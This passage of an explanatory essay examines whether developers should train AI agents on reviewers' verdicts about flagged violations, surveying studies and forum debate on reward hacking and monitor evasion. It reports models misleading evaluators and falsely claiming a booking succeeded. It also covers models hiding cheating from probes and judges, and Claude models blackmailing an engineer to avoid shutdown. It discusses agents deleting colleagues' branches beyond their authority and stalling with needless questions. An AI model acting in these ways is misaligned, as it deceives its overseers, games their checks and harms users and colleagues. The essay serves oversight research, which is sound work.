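Most of the remaining confirmations are mistakes about harmless actions. Reviewers also have time to open 60 flags they used to skip, and in the last two cases they find two or three harmful actions among them.

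Confirmations fall by about 85% or more whether the agent has become safe or has shifted to violations that go undetected. Telling these cases apart would require a large random audit.

When hidden violations are this rare, audits are more useful for measurement than for training, unless someone carefully checks each confirmation before it is used. If reviewers audited 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged actions, each harmful one would have a 0.76% chance of detection, and a penalty of about 132g would be enough to deter it. But nearly all the confirmations would be wrong, so nearly every penalty would punish a harmless action.

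### Early experiments on human approval

Two studies from 2024 examined whether a model trained to win approval learns to get approval it doesn't deserve. Both used small models that are now well out of date.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. They asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each answer, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

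| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs caught before training | Wrong outputs caught after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training than before. Evaluators didn't try less hard, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds versus 540) and ran slightly more tests.

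Wen and colleagues did not use the evaluators' verdicts in training. For questions, the reward came from a model that imitated other people's judgements. For programs, it came from the two simplest tests, chosen to resemble the checks that people had run in a pilot. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in these substitutes for human judgement that real people shared. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often.

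In triage, p can therefore fall during training. If reviewers' recall in the running example dropped in the same proportion as it did for programs, from 75% to about 56%, the average chance of detection would drop from 0.45 to 0.33. The penalty needed to deter violations would then rise from 2.2g to 3g, so a penalty of 2.5g would no longer be enough, even if every violation were equally detectable.

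*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the reward, with language models playing the users. In one task, which resembles agent oversight, the model tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. Users gave worse ratings when they were told about the error, and the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

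In a therapy-like setting, even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give those users harmful advice and behave properly with the rest. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

An agent could similarly learn to overstep its permissions more often with users who approve everything. That risk is greater for permission prompts than for later review by a security analyst, because the agent interacts with the user and may remember past approvals, but usually knows nothing about the analyst. Williams and colleagues make the same distinction between users and paid annotators, and note that a model can still learn to exploit weaknesses that most annotators share.

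They also had a second model read each conversation before training and discard those it judged harmful. In the booking task, this stopped the false reports of success, but the model began to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder to recognise as misconduct. Treating the discarded conversations as negative examples sometimes helped, but no approach worked best across all the tasks. Mixing in general safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful advice but made the model look better on safety tests.

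### When flags send answers to reliable reviewers

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) later tested whether better detection can prevent this, using a process that closely resembles triage. Each of the 65,000 examples paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one. A lie detector read a model's internal activations and flagged suspected lies. Flagged answers went to expensive reviewers who always recognised a lie, while unflagged answers went to cheap reviewers who tended to prefer the lie. Both groups of reviewers were simulated.

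In the simulated reviewers' preferences, a truthful answer was worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2, and a detected lie −1. An undetected lie therefore scored 1 point more than the truth, and detection lowered a lie's score by 3, so lying should score worse than truthfulness on average once the detector catches more than a third of lies. In fact, the detector had to catch a much larger share than that.

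When Cundy and Gleave trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, it became mostly honest only if the detector's recall was above about 0.7. Below that, it lied in more than 85% of its answers. The change was abrupt, though the threshold varied between roughly 0.6 and 0.75 depending on the reward model.

The averaging problem explains why a third isn't enough. A detector that catches 60% of the lies in a dataset can catch a much smaller share of some kinds. GRPO lets the model try many answers and reinforces the ones that score best, so the model can learn to tell lies that the detector misses. The deceptive models evaded the detector used in their training nearly every time, so p for these lies was close to zero, whatever the average had been at the start.

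At high recall, undetected lies are too rare for the reward model to learn what distinguishes them. A version of the reward model trained on the exact rewards recognised about 70% of undetected lies when the detector's recall was around 60%, but only 35% when recall was 88%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this accounts for the whole change.

The training method also mattered. DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas GRPO has the model generate new answers and learn which ones succeed. DPO kept the share of lies below 25% at realistic levels of recall. The original model already lied in about 22% of its answers, so with weaker detectors DPO mainly prevented an increase in lying.

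Training once on an old triage log would resemble DPO in this respect. If the developer then deployed the new agent, collected fresh verdicts and trained again, the agent would effectively be experimenting on its reviewers, though more slowly. DPO's good result may not hold after many such rounds.

Another safeguard is KL regularisation, which penalises a model for moving far from a trusted starting version. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, strong regularisation brought the share of lies towards zero, while weak regularisation let undetected lies rise to about 90% of answers. When the detector caught 91%, the strength of regularisation made much less difference.

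In these experiments, the chance of detection equals the detector's recall, because reviewers check every flag and never miss a lie. In the running example, reviewers leave some flags unopened and miss some of the violations they do open. If they confirm 75% of the violations they open, they would have to open 93% of all violations for the overall chance of detection to reach 0.7. With reviewers like Anthropic's testers, that chance couldn't exceed 0.136 even if they opened every violation. The 0.7 is specific to this dataset and these rewards, so a developer can't treat it as a safety threshold, but the calculation shows how much weak human review can reduce the chance of detection.

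Cundy and Gleave also compared flag-led review with random checks. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies and the developer can afford 18,000 expensive reviews, including those needed to train a detector. A detector that catches 80% of lies would bring the average reward for a lie down to −0.4. Random checks would leave it at about 1.5, higher than the reward for honesty. This assumes that the model doesn't learn to evade the detector. If it learns to tell lies the detector misses, flag-led review loses its advantage, but random checks are still just as likely to select those lies.

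Preliminary evidence also supports having a person remove false alarms before training. In a version of the process without human review, every flag counted as a lie. The results were similar at recall between 50% and 90%, but lying increased again above 90%, where the detector also flagged many truthful answers. Cundy and Gleave suggest that penalizing these answers gave the model extra information about what the detector reacted to.

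### Random errors and errors the agent can learn

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, separated a monitor's accuracy from the pattern of its mistakes. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in three environments where it learned to cheat without any prompting to do so:

- In a coding task, the model could replace the tests that graded its program.
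- In a medical chat, it got half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis.
- In a biography task, the reward gave twice as much weight to detail as to accuracy, and the model learned to invent facts.

The researchers ran every experiment ten times with different random seeds. They tested monitors mostly on the coding task. One monitor was a larger language model acting as a judge. Another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations. For comparison, they simulated monitors by taking the correct labels and reversing a random 10%, 30% or 50% of them, so the mistakes had no pattern for the model to learn.

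Most runs still ended in cheating when the judge or the probe penalised it. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy at suppressing cheating and preserving the model's ability to solve problems.

A program earned a reward of 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and lost 3 if a monitor flagged it. When cheating began to rise sharply, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. Wong and colleagues calculate the first row of the table below, and the other rows apply the same method to each monitor's error rates before training.

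| Monitor | Cheating caught | False-positive rate | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

If the judge's errors had been random, cheating would have earned barely more reward than honesty. The 70% monitor left a much larger incentive to cheat, yet it did at least as well as the judge, which is strong evidence that the pattern of the judge's errors mattered. The probe's result is weaker evidence because the probe missed about half of the cheating from the start, so cheating would have earned more reward than honesty even if the misses had been random.

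Wong and colleagues also observed the evasion directly. Against the judge, the model increasingly surrounded its cheating with text that made the cheating look legitimate. Against the probe, it first exploited mistakes the probe already made, then shifted its internal activations so that the probe's scores fell. It learned this from the penalties alone, with no access to the probe.

Adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem. Over the first three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% as the model trained against it. The accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs. More capable judges held up better during training, although all the judges had performed similarly beforehand. After training with the strongest judge, the model solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for the original one.

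Human reviewers miss some violations at random and miss other kinds every time. A larger penalty can partly compensate for the random misses, but not for the consistent ones. Two groups of reviewers with 75% recall could therefore train very different agents, so a developer should measure recall separately for each kind of action before using verdicts as rewards.

### Penalising violations or discarding them

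Penalizing a response gives the agent more information about the monitor than removing the response from training does, which makes penalties both more effective and more exploitable. Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the threshold for applying it, and whether it was fixed or rose with the monitor's score. They also tested screening, which drops flagged responses from training.

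Weak or infrequent penalties didn't stop the cheating. Stronger ones suppressed more of it but could become the main thing the model learned from. When the penalty rose with the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that avoided flags without attempting the problem. Overall, only 12 of the study's 670 training runs collapsed this way. An agent under heavy penalties might similarly learn to do nothing.

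Screening with the probe prevented the shift in internal activations, because the model no longer got a direct signal about what lowered the probe's score. The model still cheated in ways the probe had always missed. Screening with the judge did not help.

Even when the researchers used perfect labels to remove every response identified as cheating, the model still learned to cheat in 4 of 10 runs. The labels covered only successful cheating, so the training data still included failed attempts to replace the tests, as well as responses that replaced the tests but also solved the problem. Training on those examples made attempts to replace the tests more common.

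Triage would leave similar examples of unauthorized actions in the training data. If an agent tries to delete a colleague's branch and the server refuses, a reviewer might dismiss the flag because no harm resulted, and the attempt would stay in the data. To prevent this, reviewers would have to confirm flags on actions that exceed the user's authority, even when those actions do no damage.

A developer could also discard every flagged action, whatever the verdict. In the running example, this would remove 80 of the 100 harmful actions rather than 45, along with 920 harmless ones, less than 1% of the data. Wong and colleagues move in this direction by pairing screening with a more sensitive monitor. But the discarded actions would include risky ones that users had authorised, and an agent that was never trained on those might become overcautious. Whether to train on detected violations at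 all is also disputed.

Another approach is to reduce g, the gain from a violation. With easier coding problems, the model cheated in 60% of unmonitored runs, compared with 100% on the standard set. Honest attempts at the easier problems initially succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 20% on the standard set, so cheating offered about 1.5 extra points rather than 2.4. The equivalent for an agent might be to give it full credit when it stops during a cleanup to ask which branches to delete, so that it has less to gain from guessing.

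Combining these changes worked well in some cases. In the medical chat, sycophancy fell by 22 to 23 percentage points from the unmonitored level with a more sensitive monitor, easier problems, and either a stronger judge or screening by the probe. This brought it to about the level in training without the loophole. In the biography task, the improved judge cut the rate of invented detail by 86 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9.

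These results come from one small model that answered without visible reasoning, in environments where the researchers knew the loophole and could label every response. Real violations are more varied. Larger models may find subtler ways to evade a monitor, but their monitors may also be more capable.

### Learning what the grader wants

An agent can behave well in training because it has adopted the intended goal or because it has learned what its grader rewards. The two cases look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

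Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor.

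| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on style, such as which quotation marks to use, although the strength of the trend varied. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed little. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training on cheating raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

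The invented documents may have favoured one side in ways the researchers didn't notice, and other training runs may turn out differently. But the change was so large that it's hard to assume good behaviour under review will continue without review.

Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may only change such a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards in particular settings. They did not test this on triage, but if it applies there, an agent penalised for deleting server branches could learn that reviewers object to those deletions without learning to stay within the user's instructions. It would then behave well where it expected review, which is the outcome in the running example where 40 violations remain.

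### From these experiments to real triage logs

No published study appears to have trained an agent on real triage logs, so the argument combines results from different settings.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training on imitations of human judgement can make real people worse at catching errors | Shown by Wen and colleagues |
| A model can single out the people who reward bad behaviour | Shown by Williams and colleagues with simulated users |
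| Flag-led review can produce honesty or undetected lies, depending on recall and training method | Shown by Cundy and Gleave with simulated reviewers |
| A model can learn a monitor's systematic errors | Shown by Wong and colleagues with automated monitors |
| An agent can learn human reviewers' blind spots from their triage decisions | Inferred |
| Violations that never get a verdict survive training | Inferred, and depends on how the agent generalises |

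The closest example in real use comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards for its coding agent, Composer, and produces a new version about every five hours. According to a summary by daily.dev, users kept the agent's edits slightly more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by about 3%. The agent also learned to avoid bad scores by making tool calls that failed, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Feedback from real users can therefore teach a deployed agent to game its rewards, although these users were reacting to the quality of its work rather than judging whether its actions were safe.

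Triage produces far fewer labels than any of these systems use. Each of Wong and colleagues' coding runs generated 102,400 responses, and a monitor could score every one. The running example has about as many actions but only 500 verdicts. An agent trained directly on so few verdicts would have little opportunity to learn what reviewers miss.

A developer would therefore probably train a reward model on the verdicts and use it to score every attempt, much as Cundy and Gleave did with their simulated labels. The reward model might extend the reviewers' judgements to violations they never saw, so fewer would survive. But if reviewers wrongly dismissed flags on unauthorised branch deletions, it could also learn that these deletions are acceptable and reward the agent for them thousands of times.

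## Whether confirmed violations should be trained on at all

Training on confirmed violations may be a mistake even when every label is correct. Suppose a second review removes the 5 wrong confirmations from the running example, leaving 45 actions that everyone agrees were violations. Training on these may remove only the kinds of violation that the monitor flags and reviewers recognise. Flags would then become rarer whether or not the agent had improved, so the developer would also lose a way of measuring the problem. But if the developer doesn't train on them, the agent keeps a known fault and may delete another colleague's branches.

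### A framework for the decision

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, turns this choice into a calculation. A schemer is a model that pursues goals its developers didn't intend and hides this from them. The post considers three kinds of model that a training run might produce:

- an aligned model, with probability A
- a weak schemer, which the monitor catches at least some of the time, with probability W
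- a strong schemer, which evades the monitor, with probability S.

In the simplest version, training against the monitor eliminates weak schemers and does nothing else. Their probability passes to the other two kinds in proportion:

P(strong schemer after training) = S / (A + S)

In the post's example, W is 0.6, A is 0.3 and S is 0.1. Training raises the chance of an aligned model from 30% to 75%, but also raises the chance of a strong schemer from 10% to 25%.

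Training might do better than this by teaching the model something general. The post measures this with a coefficient R, which is the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers after training, divided by the same ratio without it. If R is 1, nothing generalises, and if it is below 1, training favours hiding. Strong schemers become no more likely than before only if:

R ≥ 1 + W / A

In the example, R has to be at least 3. The post finds little evidence that training would generalise that well, so it advises against training.

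A high W counts against training, so the more candidate models the monitor catches, the more cautious the developer should be. Many examples from a single version of the model, like the 45 confirmations here, are less worrying than misbehavior across many versions.

The condition only ensures that strong schemers don't become more likely, and leaves out the benefit of removing weak ones. That makes sense for a model that is trying to escape oversight, since catching it may prevent nearly all the harm, but less sense for overeager actions, which involve no scheming. If a detected violation does h times as much harm as an undetected one, training with no generalisation still reduces the expected harm when h is greater than S / (A + S), or 25% in the running example. Reviewers in that example see a deletion only after it has run. Detection helps the team restore the branch sooner, but a detected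 deletion probably still does more than a quarter of the harm of an undetected one. For common, minor violations, the calculation tends to favour training, as long as the developer has another way to measure the violations that remain.

Commenters on the post doubt that developers have one. One objects that training against a monitor ruins it as a measuring tool, and that companies have an incentive to declare success once the most obvious monitor no longer shows a problem. The same commenter doubts that anyone can estimate R. The post suggests training against some monitors and testing with others whose errors are uncorrelated, but the commenter doesn't expect researchers to find enough of them. Another argues that nobody can build a strong schemer to practise on, because by definition the builders couldn't tell that they had succeeded. A defender of training replies to the first commenter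 that watching the same minor failure recur is of little use, and that removing it makes the model safer to use for other work.

### Discarding models that fail

A developer can also respond to a detected schemer by discarding the model and training again, so the model has no chance to learn what the monitor missed. MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* shows how much this could matter, using an example in which only 10% of training methods produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change can make a misaligned model pass.

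If the developer penalises failures during training, misaligned models learn to pass, and the chance that the final model is aligned stays at about 10%. If the developer runs the test only at the end and discards every model that fails, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of every 100 pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

On these numbers, a developer would need between five and six training runs on average to get one model that passes. That may be affordable for a short final stage of training but not for a whole frontier model. A commenter also objects that training methods probably succeed or fail together, so if alignment is hard, nearly all of them fail and the test has few aligned models to find. MacDermott accepts that validation does little when aligned models are very rare or the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely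 to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the chance that a model is aligned to just 2%.

The test also can't measure what is still wrong with the chosen model, since a model must pass the test to be chosen. The developer needs a second test for that.

### The case for keeping monitors out of training

The best-known evidence comes from Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), who trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and penalised it whenever a second model flagged cheating in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting). According to Hochberg's summary in *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), the model was more capable and better aligned after limited training, but after prolonged training it still cheated and no longer revealed its intent. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may need to avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, even if the model performs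 somewhat worse as a result.

A short trial of the same penalty would have looked like a success. Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, explains the delay with a mathematical model in which training works like natural selection. In the model, concealed cheating is rare at first, so it takes time to spread after a penalty makes it better rewarded than open cheating.

According to Hochberg, when OpenAI's misalignment monitors flag a sample, the company now keeps it in training and leaves its reward unchanged. This protects the monitors, but training still reinforces any violation that earned a high reward, so the developer has to correct the reward in some other way.

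Separation is also difficult to maintain. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that the company had mistakenly graded the reasoning of several released models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability (how well the reasoning reveals what a model is doing), but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out in its review of the report that a model could learn to leave one rare misaligned goal out of its reasoning without changing its overall monitorability score. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic, including a technical error that went unnoticed through several models.

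Penalizing an agent for confirmed violations could make its reasoning less informative, even if the developer never grades that reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that a model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may also learn to produce safe-looking reasoning, and penalties for confirmed violations are a form of output supervision.

### The case for training anyway

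*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that developers should be more open to training on signals from monitors. All current alignment training rewards some stand-in for good behaviour, such as whether an answer looks good to a person or another model. The post considers today's models fairly well aligned in most contexts, which it takes as evidence that imperfect signals can work. On this view, developers should choose which signals to train on and which to keep for evaluation, rather than exclude a whole class of signals from training.

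The post also relays an objection to Baker and colleagues' experiment from Josh Levy, a commenter. The monitor had access to the model's reasoning but not its tool calls or code edits, so the model could go on cheating as long as it kept its intentions out of its reasoning. If the monitor had been shown the actions too, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding everything. But Wong and colleagues' monitors did evaluate the model's outputs, and the model still learned to evade them, so access to the actions doesn't prevent evasion by itself.

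Monitors that see different evidence may be harder to evade together. In an Anthropic experiment that the post describes, researchers trained a model to hide backdoors in code. The model used its reasoning to devise subtler backdoors when the monitor saw only the code, and to argue that the backdoors were harmless when the monitor also saw the reasoning. When the researchers used both monitors, its reasoning no longer helped it get backdoors past them. This made evasion harder, but it doesn't show that the model became honest, since the researchers were rewarding it for backdoors throughout.

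Hochberg's reanalysis of published training runs gives more direct support. Researchers rewarded coding models for passing a visible test and, in some runs, penalised them when a probe detected deception. A gap of more than 30 percentage points between the pass rate on the visible test and the pass rate on all tests suggested cheating. Such gaps appeared in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty (72%), but only 13 of 90 with the largest penalty (14%).

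However, a low probe score was a poor sign of honesty. Of 119 penalised runs that ended with low scores, 75 still had a gap of more than 10 points. Penalties can therefore reduce misbehaviour but leave the developer with a monitor that underestimates it in the runs that look best.

Commenters on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* mostly insist on keeping at least one detector out of training. The post agrees that this may be very important, but suggests that training against all detectors might be safe if there are enough diverse ones. A developer who trained against all of them would have no independent way to check whether doing so was safe.

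### Updating the monitor during training

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that in some settings a developer can train against a monitor and still detect the behaviour. The researchers used probes to make two small chat models less harmful and a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model more honest. Each model generated answers, a probe scored its activations, and training pushed those activations towards ones the probe classified as harmless or honest.

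When the probe stayed fixed, the model evaded it. The probe stopped flagging its outputs, but the model's average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers updated the probe after each change to the model, harmfulness fell substantially. The reasoning model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

The researchers then trained new probes from scratch to see whether the models had become harder to probe. For harmfulness, the new probes ranked a random harmful example above a random harmless one 85% to 90% of the time, compared with 88% to 89% for the original models. For dishonesty, the figure stayed at 98% to 99%. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, had expected regular retraining of a probe to make models harder to probe, but it did not in these settings.

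The improvement in harmlessness is less impressive than it sounds because the chat models rarely refused harmful requests outright. Instead, they often produced garbled text or changed the subject. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas. An agent that responded to penalties this way would be hard to use. The honesty training did not have this side effect.

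The new probes were also tested on text from existing datasets, which may be easier to classify than any misbehaviour the trained model still produces. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) has the same limitation. After training, its monitors still flagged nearly all the cheating responses that researchers supplied, but they weren't tested on new responses from the trained models.

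The most important difference for triage is the source of the labels. The researchers updated their probes with a fixed set of labelled examples that the model couldn't influence. A developer who kept updating a monitor with new triage decisions would be relying on reviewers the agent might be learning to mislead.

If training does make a model's reasoning less informative, the damage may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and Bakker (2026) recovered most or all of the lost monitorability in three test models with an extra stage of training.

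### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how training on known failures can improve a test score without fixing the wider problem. Earlier Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the assistant's values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a dataset nearly three times as large it fell to about 1%.

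Training on such scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

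Broader training worked better. In one dataset, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, rather than facing the dilemma itself. Training on this dataset matched the best result on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in an older version of the audits. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how Claude should behave, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

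The quality of the reasoning in the examples evidently mattered a great deal, in addition to their breadth. To produce the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The problem isn't solved. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe four further failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

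A set of 45 confirmed violations resembles the first of these datasets. If the developer trains on them and then judges the agent by how many violations reviewers confirm, the training data and the test come from the same source.

### One confirmed deletion

Suppose an agent is asked to "clean up old branches" and deletes a colleague's unfinished work from the team's server. A reviewer confirms the flagged violation. The developer can use this case in several ways, which differ in what they leave as an independent check.

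| Response | How the developer uses the case | What can still serve as a check |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise the deletion | As a training example, with its label | Only monitors, reviewers and cases kept out of training |
| Repair the training task | To find out which reward to correct | The monitor and the reviewers, since their verdicts never become rewards |
| Teach a general principle | To write new and different training cases | The original deletion, and the monitor if it doesn't grade the new cases |
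| Reserve the case | Only to test later versions | The deletion, along with any reviewers and monitors reserved with it |

In Hochberg's model, penalising violations and repairing the task can have opposite effects. Suppose a training task gives the agent 1 point for a tidy list of branches, but the user's request doesn't make clear which branches to delete. The agent loses 0.05 points for the effort of an unauthorised deletion, and another 0.05 if it uses a cleanup script. Reviewers detect 75% of deletions made with the ordinary command but only 25% of those made with a script. The developer can either withhold the reward whenever reviewers detect a violation or correct the task so that unauthorised deletions are never rewarded.

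| What the agent does | Average reward if detected deletions earn nothing | Average reward if no unauthorised deletion earns anything |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes with the ordinary command | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Deletes through a script | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| Asks the user and earns no credit | 0 | 0 |

Training with the penalty favours the script, whereas after the repair the agent gains nothing by hiding the deletion, however poor the monitor is. To make the repair, the developer could give the grader a list of the branches that the user is willing to lose, and test the agent on repositories where some old-looking branches belong to other people.

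A reward for asking would also help. If the developer keeps the penalty and doesn't repair the task, asking has to earn more than 0.65 points to beat the script. The developer would need to check some of the questions, or the agent might collect the reward by asking about tasks it could have completed. According to Hochberg, OpenAI is adopting a version of this by rewarding models that correctly identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely.

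Repair is harder when the violation happened in real use, because the developer has to work out which training tasks, if any, encouraged it. No AI company appears to have published a case of tracing an overeager deletion to a training task and fixing the task. Developers also tend to repair the flaws they find through their monitors, so training may continue to reward violations that the monitors miss. Hochberg's model is theoretical, and no one has yet tested whether its payoff conditions apply to language models.

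The team could also protect branches on the server so the agent can't delete them. This prevents the damage without changing the agent, and therefore gives it no incentive to hide anything. But the agent might still overstep where there is no such protection.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests having a model describe a violation at several levels of generality and then training on the principles behind it. If an agent deleted remote branches that the user hadn't named, a narrow principle would be to delete only the remote branches that a user names. A broader one would be to get clear permission before doing anything irreversible to other people's work.

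Following Kutasov and colleagues, the developer could then write cases that look nothing like the original. For example, a user might ask for advice on clearing a shared drive that contains a former colleague's files. If the agent later stops deleting branches without permission, even though its training included no branch deletions, that is good evidence that it learned the principle.

A model may stop following its principles if other tasks reward breaking them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that models trained to have a particular character still cheated on coding tasks after further training that rewarded cheating. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages it. A developer would therefore do better to both teach the principle and fix the task than to rely on either alone.

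A developer could set aside 15 of the 45 confirmed violations as a test. If the new agent repeated none of them, its true violation rate on such cases could still be as high as 18% (the 95% upper limit). If branch deletions appear in both the training set and the test, the agent can pass by learning about branch deletions alone. Reserving whole kinds of violation, such as every unauthorised upload, tests whether the training carried over to kinds the agent wasn't trained on.

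A reserved monitor can help detect violations that the training monitor has stopped catching. Hochberg proposes running both on the same actions after training. If the reserved monitor flags more of them, hidden violations may remain. This works only if the developer does not use the reserved monitor to choose between versions of the agent, because doing so would also favour versions that evade it.

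In the running example, the two monitors' flag counts would differ only slightly. Suppose 40 hidden violations remain, and the reserved monitor catches half of them while the training monitor catches none. That gives 20 extra correct flags, but each monitor also raises about 900 false alarms, and a 2% difference in false alarms would change the count by almost as much. Reviewers would have to open the flags on which the monitors disagree to find out whether hidden violations or false alarms explain the difference.

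The people who review those flags should not be the ones whose verdicts train the agent. Using different people isn't enough, though, because Wen and colleagues' models misled evaluators who had supplied none of the training labels. The separate reviewers also need better information, such as the user's full request, the contents of the deleted branches and an account from the colleague who owned them.
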